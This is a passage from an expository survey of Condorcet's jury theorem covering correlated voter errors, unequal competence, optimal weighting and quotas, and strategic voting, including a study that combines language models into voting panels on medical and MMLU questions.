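$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\Pr(\text{majority wrong}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

For *p* = 0.8, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 0.842. If *ρ* = 0.5, dividing by √*ρ* (about 0.707) gives 1.19. A standard normal variable falls below −1.19 with probability 0.117, so no panel, however large, gets its error rate below 11.7 percent. One voter is wrong 20 percent of the time, a majority of three 16 percent, and a majority of nine 13.5 percent. If the errors were independent, a majority of three would be wrong 10.4 percent of the time and a majority of nine 2 percent.

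The table gives the permanent error for other combinations, with the single voter's error in the top row.

| Latent correlation | Competence 0.6 | Competence 0.8 | Competence 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One voter | 40% | 20% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 21.2% | 0.4% | below 0.1% |
| 0.25 | 30.6% | 4.6% | below 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 36.0% | 11.7% | 1.0% |
| 0.75 | 38.5% | 16.6% | 2.9% |

Voting together removes a much larger share of errors when the voters are skilled. At a latent correlation of 0.5, a very large panel makes four fifths fewer errors than a single voter if each voter's competence is 0.95, but only a tenth fewer if it is 0.6. The gain disappears as the latent correlation approaches 1. Li and Hai prove that, in that limit, a panel of fixed size behaves like a single voter whatever the quota.

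Latent correlation is usually larger than error correlation. With *p* = 0.8, a latent correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.29. Anyone using a reported correlation between advisers has to check which of the two it is before putting it into a formula.

Turkmen and colleagues prove that even the best possible rule, one that makes full use of the known competence and correlation, has the same error floor as majority voting. They assume that the two states are equally likely and that voters err as often in one as in the other. In an infinitely large panel, all that can be learned from the votes is how the panel split. A split of 70 to 30 in favor of "yes" can arise because the answer is yes and the case is fairly easy, or because the answer is no and the case is hard enough to mislead most voters. When voters are competent, the first explanation is always more likely,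 so the best rule is to follow the majority, even though the second explanation will sometimes be true.

Shared errors also weaken the protection of a unanimity requirement. Suppose five reviewers each wrongly approve 20 percent of bad proposals. If their errors were independent, all five would approve a bad proposal about once in 3,000 times. At a latent correlation of 0.5, all five would approve it 2.4 percent of the time, about 75 times as often. Li and Hai prove that this rate always rises with the correlation.

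A little dependence does no lasting harm in the opinion-leader model, because a mistaken leader lowers specific competence from *p* to (1 − *c*)*p* and no further. The shared factor has no lower limit, so however small its weight, some cases are misleading. The two models can be compared at the same error correlation, here for very large panels of voters with competence 0.7:

| Error correlation | Largest effective number of votes | Majority accuracy, opinion leader | Majority accuracy, shared factor |
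|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 25 | 100% | 98% |
| 0.16 | 6.25 | 70% | 85% |

The panel with a leader does slightly better at the lower correlation and much worse at the higher one, even though the panels in each row have the same competence and error correlation.

### How much correlation a majority tolerates

Competence and correlation do allow some guarantees. Kaniovski reports that Krishna Ladha proved in 1992 that both of Condorcet's conclusions survive if the average correlation stays below a certain bound. The one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the mean and variance of a quantity, leads to a bound of this kind. If *v* is the variance of the share of correct votes, a majority is wrong with probability at most

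$$\frac{v}{v+\left(p-\tfrac12\right)^2}$$

In a very large panel *v* is *rp*(1 − *p*). Putting this in, the majority is sure to beat a single voter if

$$r < \left(1-\frac{1}{2p}\right)^2$$

The bound on correlation is 0.028 for competence 0.6, 0.082 for 0.7 and 0.141 for 0.8. These are small correlations, but the bound can't be relaxed without knowing more about the panel. The bound's square root is the copying threshold in the opinion-leader model, and a huge panel with a copying rate just above that threshold is no better than one voter. In other panels, a majority can still help at much higher correlations. In the shared-factor model, it beats a single voter at every latent correlation below 1.

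The majority approaches certainty as the panel grows if the average correlation shrinks to zero, because the variance of the share then shrinks to zero too. Pivato proved this for a broad class of voting rules, including plurality rule and the Borda count, even if average competence declines with size, provided it does not decline too fast. Large groups can meet the condition when dependence is local. Suppose each of 1,001 voters has an error correlation of 0.5 with ten friends and none with anybody else. The average over all pairs is only 0.005, and the panel is equivalent to 167 independent votes. Pivato shows that groups connected by a social network can meet the condition as long as the network is not too richly connected.

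By contrast, a newspaper that everybody reads links every voter to every other, so the average correlation doesn't shrink as more readers join. Dietrich and Spiekermann complain that many of the weaker independence conditions in this literature are mathematically convenient but hard to interpret, and that they still imply infallibility.

In 1993 Ladha took a different approach and assumed only that the voters are interchangeable, so that the probability of a voting pattern depends on how many votes are right and not on whose they are. By a theorem of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, an endless supply of such voters behaves as if chance first drew a specific competence *q* for the case and each voter then voted independently with that competence. Two voters are both right with probability equal to the average of *q*², so

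$$r = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)}{p(1-p)}$$

Error correlation in such a panel measures how much specific competence varies from case to case, and is never negative. Ladha's theorem gives conditions under which the majority is still more likely to be right than any one voter, and Dietrich and Spiekermann later generalized it.

Voters may also influence each other. Berg (1993), in *Condorcet's jury theorem, dependency among jurors*, modeled this by drawing balls from an urn. Suppose the urn starts with two balls marked "right" and one marked "wrong". The first voter draws a ball, votes accordingly, and puts it back together with another ball of the same kind. Each later voter does the same, so every vote makes similar votes more likely. Before the drawing starts, each voter has a two-thirds chance of being right, and the error correlation between any two is 0.25. A majority vote is right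 70 percent of the time with three voters and 75 percent with a very large panel. The larger panel gains so little because the early draws largely determine the later mix of balls, and an unlucky start can leave most voters wrong. If the urn starts with six right balls and three wrong ones, each added ball changes the mix less. The correlation drops to 0.1, and the majority of a very large panel is right 86 percent of the time.

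Berg and Ladha found that with this kind of contagion a group is still more reliable than an individual but never approaches certainty. When voters keep the balls they draw, their errors are negatively correlated, and the majority approaches certainty as the urn and the panel grow. If three voters draw all the balls from the three-ball urn, exactly one of them is wrong every time, so the majority is always right, as in the panel at the start of this section.

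### Why pairwise figures can mislead

The three voters who drew from the urn and put extra balls back had competence 2/3, an error correlation of 0.25 and a majority accuracy of 70 percent. The worst possible panel of three has the same competence and error correlation, but its majority is right only half the time. A third panel also shares both figures, but its majority is right 83 percent of the time. All three of its voters are right in a third of cases, exactly one is wrong in half, and all three are wrong in the remaining sixth. Someone who compared the voters two at a time could not tell these panels apart. Errors in the worst panel always occur in pairs, which is enough to decide the vote, while errors in the best occur either singly, and are outvoted, or all together, when two would have been enough to decide the vote.

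Kaniovski worked out how wide the range is. For three voters with competence 0.75 and an error correlation of 0.2, majority accuracy can be as low as 0.70, which is worse than one voter, or as high as 0.90. Even when every pair is uncorrelated it can lie anywhere from 0.813 to 0.938, although full independence would make it 0.844. To get a single figure one has to assume something about how errors overlap among three or more voters. Kaniovski compared three such assumptions for the panel with correlation 0.2:

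| Assumption | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.700 |
| No correlation beyond pairs | 0.788 |
| As random as the known figures allow (maximum entropy) | 0.804 |
| As close as possible to independent voting (least squares) | 0.844 |
| Best case | 0.900 |

The assumption that there is no correlation beyond pairs leads to the conclusion most people would expect. If voters are competent, positive correlation always lowers majority accuracy and negative correlation always raises it. For three voters, the gain over a single voter works out to

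$$p(1-p)(2p-1)(1-3r)$$

The gain disappears when *r* reaches one third and becomes a loss above that. Enlarging the panel can also hurt. With competence 0.6 and an error correlation of 0.2, a panel of three is right 61.9 percent of the time, a panel of five 61.3 percent and a panel of eleven 53 percent.

But under this assumption, the figure for eleven voters requires a very strange panel, in which there are never exactly six or exactly seven correct votes. The assumption also rules out error correlations above 2/(*n* − 1), so errors in a large panel can be only weakly correlated. This limit must come from leaving out the higher-order correlations. Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2026), in *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments*, attribute it to treating all voters alike, but the opinion-leader model also treats them alike and allows any error correlation up to 1 in a panel of any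 size. The same caution applies to Kaniovski and Zaigraev's finding that, in a model where jurors grow both more skilled and more alike over time, juries of three or five end up worse than a single learner while juries of seven or more can do better.

Under the least-squares assumption, correlation does not change majority accuracy. For the panel in the table, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.2 makes unanimous right and unanimous wrong votes each more likely by 0.056, and makes split votes less likely by equal amounts on both sides. Kaniovski (2009), in *An invariance result for homogeneous juries with correlated votes*, proved that panels whose majority accuracy is unaffected by correlation exist in every size. Negative correlation does not guarantee a more accurate majority. Three voters who are each right half the time, with an error correlation of −0.2, can have a majority that is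 right anywhere from 40 to 60 percent of the time.

An average over pairs can also hide a bloc. Suppose a panel has seven members, each with competence 0.7. Five always give the same answer, and the other two are independent of them and of each other. The average error correlation is 0.48, which gives an effective number of 1.8 votes, even though the panel has three independent opinions. The five win every vote, so the panel is right 70 percent of the time. If the five first settle on one vote between them, the panel becomes three independent voters and is right 78 percent of the time. According to Pivato, Guillermo Owen argued in 1986 that when voters fall into internally correlated subgroups, an indirect vote of this kind, like an electoral college, can be more reliable than a direct one.

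## Voters of unequal competence: whom to include and how to weight them

Suppose two general practitioners join a specialist in judging whether scans show cancer, and the three decide by majority vote. The specialist is right 90 percent of the time, each general practitioner is right 60 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The general practitioners change the decision only when both disagree with the specialist. They correct a mistake with probability 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 and overturn a right answer with probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, so accuracy falls from 90 percent to 79.2 percent.

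More general practitioners eventually repair the damage, but it takes a great many of them:

| Voters at 0.6 who join the specialist | 0 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 32 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority accuracy | 0.900 | 0.792 | 0.786 | 0.814 | 0.861 | 0.901 | 0.982 |

The majority first becomes more accurate than the specialist when 32 others have joined. Like Condorcet's jury, this panel approaches certainty as it grows, but a patient who could consult the specialist and up to 30 others would do better to consult the specialist alone.

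Adding two newcomers to a single voter improves accuracy if the product of the newcomers' odds of being right, *p*/(1 − *p*), is greater than that voter's odds. The specialist's odds are 9 and each general practitioner's are 1.5, so adding two general practitioners, whose odds multiply to 2.25, lowers accuracy. Two colleagues with competence 0.75 would have odds of 3 each and would leave accuracy unchanged. The same rule applies to any odd panel of equally competent voters, because two newcomers can change the result only when the panel is split by one vote, and the odds that such a majority is right equal a single member's odds.

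Somewhat weaker voters can therefore improve a panel. Adding two voters who are each right with probability 0.7 makes a panel of 0.8 voters more accurate, because the product of the two new voters' odds of being right (2.33 × 2.33 ≈ 5.4) is greater than the odds for one existing voter (4). Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983) call this result "Stupidity Can Sometimes Be Offset by Numbers" in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*.

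Majority accuracy is harder to predict when members differ in competence. Feld and Grofman (1984), in *The accuracy of group majority decisions in groups with added members*, proved that if every member's competence is at least one half, the majority is at least as accurate as the average member, and adding someone more accurate than the majority always makes it more accurate. Adding someone who is only better than the average member can make it less accurate. For example, two perfect voters and one who tosses a coin always reach the right decision. If a fourth voter joins with competence 0.9, above the group's average of 0.83, and a coin toss settles ties, accuracy drops to 97.5 percent.

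If one member's competence is below one half, adding a voter who is more accurate than the current majority can still make the group less accurate. In Feld and Grofman's example, a panel has competences 0, 0.8 and 0.8, and its majority is right 64 percent of the time. Adding a fourth voter with competence 0.65 lowers this to 63.2 percent.

### Large panels with mixed competence

Owen, Grofman and Feld showed in *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (1989) that if voters are independent and their average competence is fixed above one half, majority accuracy approaches 1 as the group grows, however unevenly competence is spread. Philip Boland published a similar result the same year. The Chebyshev argument for equal voters still works because, for a given average, unequal competence reduces the variance of the number of correct votes. The earlier bound on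 the probability of a wrong majority therefore holds with the average in place of *p*.

In a small panel, an average competence above one half does not guarantee that the majority will be right more than half the time. Owen and colleagues give the example of three voters with competences of 1, 0.28 and 0.28. Their average is 0.52, but the majority is right only if at least one of the weak voters is, which happens 48 percent of the time. With competences of 0.72, 0.72 and 0, the average is 0.48, but the majority is right 52 percent of the time.

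If the voters' average competence is exactly one half, a very large panel's accuracy can lie anywhere from 39 to 61 percent. To reach the upper end, just under half of the voters must always be wrong and the rest almost always right. The majority is then right only if all the better voters are right. In a panel of *n*, each of these (*n* + 1)/2 voters errs with probability 1/(*n* + 1), so the probability that none errs approaches *e*<sup>−1/2</sup>, or about 0.61, as *n* grows.

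Voters added to a growing panel may also be less and less competent, so that average competence falls toward one half. Paroush (1998), in *Stay away from fair coins*, showed that accuracy still approaches 1 if every voter's competence exceeds one half by at least some fixed amount, but that being better than a coin toss is not enough. Suppose the voters' competences exceed one half by 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on. Among a million voters, the expected number of correct votes is only about 13 more than half, while chance typically moves the count by about 500. The majority is therefore right about 51 percent of the time, whereas the first voter alone would be right 83 percent of the time.

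Berend and Paroush (1998), in *When is Condorcet's Jury Theorem valid?*, found the exact dividing line for independent voters. If *p̄* is the average competence of the first *n* voters, majority accuracy approaches 1 if and only if

$$\left(\bar p-\tfrac12\right)\sqrt{n}\;\to\;\infty$$

The expected surplus of correct votes over half is *n*(*p̄* − ½), and the chance variation in the count grows with √*n*. The condition requires the surplus to grow faster than the variation. It assumes that some fixed share of the voters are neither almost always right nor almost always wrong, which would be true of any real electorate.

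### The best weights for independent voters

A panel doesn't have to count every vote equally. Suppose the two options are equally likely to be correct before anyone votes, and each voter is equally competent whichever option is correct. By Bayes' theorem, each vote then multiplies or divides an option's odds of being correct by the voter's own odds, just as with equally competent voters. If the voters are independent, these factors simply multiply:

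$$\text{odds that "yes" is correct}=\prod_{i\text{ votes yes}}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\;\times\prod_{i\text{ votes no}}\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

The most accurate rule chooses "yes" when these odds are above 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which each vote counts for or against "yes" with weight

$$w_i=\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

The best rule is a weighted majority. *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) and *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) brought this result into the study of voting. After proving it, Shapley and Grofman learned that engineers working on pattern recognition and automata already knew the mathematics.

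A voter with competence 0.5 has weight zero, and a voter below 0.5 has a negative weight, so the rule counts that vote for the opposite option. The weights in the table use natural logarithms.

| Competence | Weight | Voters at 0.6 needed to outweigh one such voter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.405 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 0.847 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 1.386 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 2.197 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 4.595 | 12 |

In the opening example, the general practitioners have a combined weight of 0.81 against the specialist's 2.20, so under the best rule the specialist's vote always decides and accuracy stays at 90 percent. An expert with accuracy 0.8 should outweigh three voters with accuracy 0.6, but not four who all disagree with the expert.

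Under the best weights, an extra independent voter never lowers accuracy, because the new vote can always be given a weight of zero. But the gain may be tiny. If four voters who are each right 60 percent of the time join an expert who is right 80 percent of the time, the weighted panel is right 80.5 percent of the time. An unweighted majority of the five is right only 75 percent of the time, so the weights here mainly prevent the weaker voters from making the panel less accurate than the expert alone.

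Weighting helps more when there are several experts. Shapley and Grofman consider competences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. A single expert is right 90 percent of the time, an unweighted majority 87.7 percent and a weighted majority 92.7 percent. The weighted rule follows the two experts when they agree and otherwise follows the majority of the other three. Many other weights lead to the same decisions, so a panel often needs only a rough idea of its members' competence. Log-odds weights have the advantage that each depends only on that voter's own competence, so a voter can keep the same weight in any panel.

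The weights also explain a stranger example by Paroush, in which every voter is better than a coin toss but no majority, however large, is more accurate than the first voter. Suppose the competences are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.55, 0.525 and so on, where each weight after the third is half the previous one. The later weights add up to no more than the first voter's 2.197, so no rule, including simple majority, can do better than following the first voter, whatever the size of the panel.

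Using the weights requires knowing how competent each voter is. When there is no record of correct answers, Grofman and colleagues suggest using the share of questions on which a voter agrees with the panel's majority. If voters are independent, the amount by which this share exceeds one half is roughly proportional to the amount by which the voter's competence exceeds one half. They compare this to grading a true-false exam without an answer key. The method fails if some voters err together. In the earlier panel of seven, where every member had competence 0.7 and five always gave the same answer, those five would always agree with the majority and appear perfect. The other two would agree with it 58 percent of the time and appear barely better than chance.

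### Prior odds and the costs of errors

Often one option is more likely from the start, or one kind of mistake is worse. Let *π* be the probability that "yes" is correct before anyone votes. The rule with the lowest expected cost chooses "yes" if

$$\sum_{\text{yes votes}} w_i-\sum_{\text{no votes}} w_i\;>\;\log\frac{(1-\pi)\times\text{cost of a wrong "yes"}}{\pi\times\text{cost of a wrong "no"}}$$

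The weights stay the same, but the required lead changes. When voters are equally competent, this changes the quota, which is the number of votes required to choose "yes".

Suppose half of all defendants are guilty, and convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as freeing a guilty one. The right-hand side is then log 10, or 2.30. In a jury of eleven with competence 0.8, seven votes should be enough to convict. At competence 0.6, the jury should require nine because each vote is weaker evidence. The rule sets the required lead in votes, not the percentage, so a lead of three is still enough with 101 independent jurors at 0.8, and 52 votes should convict. A fixed two-thirds requirement would be much too strict for such a jury, though few people would trust the independence assumption enough to convict on a vote of 52 to 49.

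Voters may also be better at recognizing one state than the other. In *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees*, Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2007) show that the best rule is still a weighted vote with a threshold, even if some voters are wrong more often than right. A voter's judgment is useful as long as the voter is more likely to say "yes" when "yes" is correct than when it isn't.

This resolves the earlier example of jurors who vote correctly 90 percent of the time when the defendant is guilty but only 40 percent of the time when the defendant is innocent. A vote to convict multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, while a vote to acquit divides them by 0.4/0.1 = 4, so one vote to acquit outweighs three votes to convict, but not four. If half the defendants are guilty and both mistakes are equally bad, a jury of eleven should require nine votes for conviction. It is then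 right about 90 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent under simple majority rule. A very large jury of such jurors would almost always be right under any quota for conviction between 60 and 90 percent of the votes.

A secret ballot rules out weighting people's votes differently. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich call the best quota rule for equally weighted votes "second best". The choice of quota can also affect how members vote, which is a separate problem.

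In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) used similar reasoning to compare organizations that screen projects. In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every screener approves it, while in a polyarchy one approval is enough. *Polyarchy* here means decentralized authority, as when an inventor rejected by one firm can try another.

Suppose each of two independent screeners approves 80 percent of good projects and 20 percent of bad ones. The hierarchy accepts 64 percent of the good projects and 4 percent of the bad. The polyarchy accepts 96 percent of the good and 36 percent of the bad. The two organizations decide differently only when the screeners disagree, and here a split vote leaves the odds exactly where they were. The polyarchy is therefore better if the good projects in the pool are worth more in total than the bad ones would lose. In general,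 if screeners approve good projects with probability *a* and bad ones with probability *b*, it is better when

$$\frac{\text{share of good projects}\times\text{gain from each}}{\text{share of bad projects}\times\text{loss from each}}\times\frac{a(1-a)}{b(1-b)}>1$$

The last fraction is the probability of a split vote on a good project divided by the probability of one on a bad project. If screeners approve 90 percent of good projects and 60 percent of bad ones, it is 0.375, so a split vote is evidence against the project and favors the stricter rule. Sah and Stiglitz judged that, for typical investment projects, the conditions favoring polyarchies are more plausible. Where good candidates are rare or one bad approval is disastrous, the same inequality favors the stricter rule.

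*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) treats hierarchies and polyarchies as special cases of a committee with an adjustable quota, but notes that their evaluation costs can differ. If one project in ten is good and screeners approve 80 percent of good projects and 20 percent of bad ones, the first screener approves 26 percent of projects. A hierarchy sends only these to the second screener, while a polyarchy sends the other 74 percent.

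### How many always-wrong voters a panel can tolerate

Some voters may be wrong every time, because they are hostile or have a defect that reverses their answers. Suppose a share *s* of a large panel is always wrong, and the others are independent with competence *p*. Average competence is (1 − *s*)*p*, so by Owen and colleagues' theorem the majority approaches certainty if

$$s<1-\frac{1}{2p}$$

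The limit is 16.7 percent for *p* = 0.6, 37.5 percent for *p* = 0.8 and 44.4 percent for *p* = 0.9. The formula matches the copying threshold in the opinion-leader model because, when the leader is mistaken, anyone who copies them is certain to vote wrongly.

This is reassuring only if the panel is large. If three voters out of nine are always wrong and the other six have competence 0.8, the majority is right only when at least five of the six are right. This happens 66 percent of the time, whereas any one of the six alone would be right 80 percent of the time. With 33 always-wrong voters out of 99, and the rest still at 0.8, the majority is right roughly 85 percent of the time.

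The result also requires that the always-wrong voters do not influence the others and that the others do not share causes of error. If the others do share causes of error, the limit applies to each case separately, with specific competence in place of *p*. When a fifth of a large panel is always wrong, the majority vote fails in every case where the other voters' specific competence is below 0.625. In the shared-factor model with competence 0.8 and latent correlation 0.5, the always-wrong voters raise the permanent error from 11.7 percent to about 19 percent. Someone who knew which voters were always wrong could reverse their votes and always be right, but hostile voters therefore have a strong reason to vote correctly some of the time.

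### Weights and selection when errors are correlated

Log-odds weights can make a panel much less accurate if voters are not independent. Suppose a panel has an expert who is right 80 percent of the time and four voters who are each right 60 percent of the time and always give the same answer. The four should together count as one voter, but log-odds weighting counts them as separate sources of evidence, with a total weight of 1.62 against the expert's 1.39. The four therefore win every disagreement, and the panel is right 60 percent of the time instead of 80.

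Where dependence is only partial, later votes in a bloc still add something. Grofman and colleagues give a formula for a bloc in which each member copies a leader with probability *c* and otherwise votes independently, with everyone at competence *p*. If they all vote the same way, the leader's vote keeps its full weight, and each further vote adds only

$$\log\frac{c+(1-c)p}{c+(1-c)(1-p)}$$

At *p* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.5 this is 0.134, about a third of an independent vote.

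For panels that divide into separate blocs, Shapley and Grofman recommend finding the best rule within each bloc and then weighting the bloc as if it were one voter. Under some other patterns of dependence, no weighted vote is the best rule. In one of their examples, one of three voters is certain to be wrong, but nobody knows which one, and the other two are independently right with probability *r*. If *r* is 0.9, the majority is right 81 percent of the time. But the three can agree only when all are wrong, so a rule that follows split majorities and reverses unanimous ones is right 82 percent of the time, and no set of fixed weights can reproduce it.

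Correlation also changes whom to include. Turkmen and colleagues proved that if voters are independent and each is better than chance, the best panel of a given size consists of the most accurate individuals. They then tested this rule on language models whose errors were correlated. They turned each of 4,183 medical exam questions into two yes/no statements, one proposing the correct answer and one a wrong answer, and had twelve models from 2024 and 2025 judge them. They used 80 percent of the statements to learn how the models' answers related to the truth and tested panels on the rest, repeating this over several runs and random splits.

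The method begins with the most informative model. It then repeatedly adds the model whose answers most reduce uncertainty about the correct answer, given the answers of the models already chosen. A model adds little if it is strong but its answers duplicate those of the chosen models, or if its answers are unusual but mostly guesses.

With five models, the information-based method had an error rate of 16.3 percent, compared with 17.0 percent for a panel of the five most accurate models. In one run, four of the five most accurate models came from OpenAI. The latent correlation was about 0.7 to 0.8 between OpenAI models and about 0.4 to 0.5 between models from different developers. The information-based method kept the best two OpenAI models and added Qwen3-235b, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, although Gemini was right only 72.9 percent of the time. A method that rewarded accuracy and penalized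 similar answers, but ignored the pattern of shared errors, did worse. Its third model was GPT-4.1 nano, which was right only 66.8 percent of the time, and its error rate leveled off at around 17.3 percent.

The gain over a single model was small. The best model in that run, GPT-5-chat, was wrong on 16.9 percent of all statements, about as often as the five most accurate models combined. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, six models chosen for information were wrong 14.1 percent of the time, the six most accurate 14.9 percent, and the best single model about 15 percent.

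On MMLU, using all 13 available models raised the error rate to about 17 percent, higher than that of the best model alone. This loss came from too little data, not from shared errors. Instead of taking a majority vote, the researchers used past statements to estimate which answer was more likely for each combination of the models' answers. Thirteen models can produce 8,192 combinations, but there were only 8,000 statements to learn from, fewer than one per combination on average.

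## Why voting one's own judgment may not be an equilibrium

A juror who wants only the right verdict may have reason to vote against her own evidence. Suppose three jurors can convict only if all of them agree. Half of all defendants are guilty, each juror's private evidence points the right way 80 percent of the time, and all three think the jury should convict if the probability of guilt is above 70 percent. One juror's evidence points to innocence. If either of the others votes to acquit, the defendant goes free whatever she does, so her vote matters only if both vote to convict. If the other two are following their own evidence, two of the three pieces point to guilt in that case. That makes the probability of guilt 80 percent, so she should vote to convict.

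The example comes from *Elections, information aggregation, and strategic voting* (1999), a survey of research on this kind of reasoning. A vote is pivotal if it changes the panel's decision. The juror may think it unlikely that both of the others will vote to convict, but her vote makes no difference in any other case, so she can ignore those cases. Under simple majority rule, her vote would be pivotal only if the other two disagreed. Their votes would then cancel out, and she should follow her own evidence.

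### Sincere voting and informative voting

Condorcet's theorem assumes that each ballot reveals the voter's signal, which game theorists call informative voting. Sincere voters, who rely only on their own signals, usually vote informatively, but *Committee decisions* (Laslier and Weibull, 2006) describes a juror who doesn't. She initially thinks guilt and innocence equally likely. She considers convicting an innocent person twice as bad as freeing a guilty one, so she wants to convict only if the probability of guilt is above two thirds. If her signal is right 60 percent of the time, a sign of guilt raises that probability only to 60 percent. If she votes sincerely, she therefore votes to acquit whichever signal she receives, so her ballot doesn't reveal her signal.

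An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no voter can do better by changing only their own. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, asked whether sincere voting is an equilibrium when all voters want the correct option. Their model has two states, and each voter receives a signal that is more likely right than wrong in either state. Signals are independent given the state. They found that if signals are more accurate in one state than in the other, sincere voting under majority rule is not an equilibrium when the panel is large enough.

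### A panel of three under majority rule

*The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2023) uses a vote on pandemic policy to illustrate the problem. A virus is either high-risk or low-risk, and everybody wants restrictions only if the risk is high. If it is high, each voter gets a "high" signal with probability 0.9. If it is low, each gets a "low" signal with probability only 0.6, so false alarms are common.

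Suppose three people vote and the two states are equally likely. A voter with a "high" signal who considers nothing else puts the probability of high risk at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4), or 0.69, and favors restrictions. But under majority rule her vote is pivotal only if the other two disagree. If they vote sincerely, one of them has a "high" signal and the other a "low" one. The probability of such a split is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 if the risk is high and 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 if it is low. Combining this with her own signal gives

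$$\Pr(\text{high risk}\mid\text{"high" signal, others split})=\frac{0.9\times0.18}{0.9\times0.18+0.4\times0.48}\approx0.46$$

She should therefore vote against restrictions even though her own signal favors them. A "low" signal would make her more confident that the risk is low, so her best strategy is to ignore her signal and always vote "low". The table shows that this strategy helps the whole panel, and that changing the quota helps more.

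| Rule and behavior | Right if risk is high | Right if risk is low | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, all vote sincerely | 0.972 | 0.648 | 0.810 |
| Majority, one always votes "low" | 0.810 | 0.840 | 0.825 |
| Three votes needed for "high", all vote sincerely | 0.729 | 0.936 | 0.833 |

If "high" requires all three votes, sincere voting is an equilibrium. A vote is now pivotal only if both other voters have "high" signals. A third "high" signal makes the probability of high risk 0.92, while a "low" signal makes it 0.46, so each voter does best to follow their own signal.

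Austen-Smith and Banks proved a general version of this result for voters with identical preferences and beliefs. If each voter's signal would be enough to settle a decision made alone, sincere voting is an equilibrium exactly when the quota is the best one for the panel. Suppose "high" needs *k* votes and everyone else votes sincerely. A pivotal voter with a "high" signal knows that the panel has exactly *k* such signals, and one with a "low" signal knows that it has *k* − 1. If *k* is the best quota, *k* "high" signals justify restrictions and *k* − 1 do not, so a pivotal voter should follow either signal. If *k* is not the best quota, a pivotal voter with one of the two signals should vote against it.

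The wrong quota distorts votes more in larger panels. Each pair of opposite signals multiplies the odds of high risk by (0.9 × 0.1)/(0.4 × 0.6) = 0.375, and a tie among the other ten members of an eleven-member panel contains five such pairs. A pivotal voter with a "high" signal should then put the probability of high risk at less than 2 percent. The best quota for eleven voters is eight, and Laslier and Weibull's formula for very large panels gives a quota of about 69 percent.

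If signals are equally accurate in both states, opposite signals cancel out, so a tie among the other voters gives no information about the state. If the states are also equally likely and the two errors equally bad, sincere voting is an equilibrium under majority rule in an odd panel of any size. With even a small difference in accuracy, it is no longer an equilibrium once the panel is large enough. For example, if signals are right 81 percent of the time in one state and 80 percent in the other, this happens at 73 voters.

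Sincere voting can still be accurate. In the pandemic example, the majority among 101 sincere voters is right 99 percent of the time. Austen-Smith and Banks instead object that wanting the right answer does not by itself give people a reason to vote as Condorcet assumed.

Voters who agree about which decision is right in each state may still disagree about how bad each error is. Laslier and Weibull give an example with three jurors whose signals are right 80 percent of the time if the defendant is innocent and 70 percent if guilty. Two jurors consider both errors equally bad, while the third, a "hawk", considers freeing a guilty person 2.05 times as bad as convicting an innocent one. Majority rule is the best rule for the group. But if the other two split and the hawk's own signal indicates innocence, the odds of guilt are 0.49 to 1. Multiplying these odds by 2.05 gives slightly more than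 1, so the hawk votes to convict.

Letting people vote one after another may not help. Eddie Dekel and Michele Piccione found that strategic voters in symmetric settings can behave just as they would in a simultaneous vote. The last voter sees all the earlier ballots, but a strategic voter considers only the cases in which their vote is pivotal, and so has already taken into account what the other ballots must be in those cases.

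### Why unanimous juries may convict the innocent

Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich show that informative voting can fail to be an equilibrium only if the two states differ in their prior probability, in how accurate the signals are, in how serious an error is, or in how many votes the rule requires. An extreme example of an asymmetric rule is one that requires a unanimous jury to convict but only a single vote to acquit.

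If jurors followed their signals, this rule would protect innocent defendants almost perfectly. But a juror whose signal indicates innocence is pivotal only if everyone else votes to convict. If there are twelve jurors whose signals are right 70 percent of the time, and the other eleven follow theirs, the odds of guilt in that case are almost 5,000 to 1, so this juror should vote to convict too. If everyone reasoned this way, they would all vote to convict, and their votes would no longer be evidence of anything.

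In 1998 Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer worked out an equilibrium between these extremes. Jurors with guilty signals vote to convict. Those with innocent signals randomize, voting to convict with some probability *σ*. If signals are right with probability *p*, each juror votes to convict a guilty defendant with probability *G* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*σ* and an innocent one with probability *I* = (1 − *p*) + *pσ*. Let *t* be the probability of guilt above which jurors want to convict, and suppose that half of all defendants are guilty. In equilibrium, a pivotal juror with an innocent signal must be indifferent between the two verdicts:

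$$\frac{1-p}{p}\left(\frac{G}{I}\right)^{n-1}=\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The left side gives the odds of guilt after one innocent signal and *n* − 1 votes to convict, and the right side gives the odds at which a juror is indifferent. As *n* grows, *G*/*I* has to approach 1, because otherwise the left side would grow without limit. For this to happen *σ* must also approach 1, so jurors with innocent signals almost always vote to convict. The two error rates approach

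$$\Pr(\text{convict}\mid\text{innocent})\to\left(\frac{(1-t)(1-p)}{t\,p}\right)^{\frac{p}{2p-1}}$$

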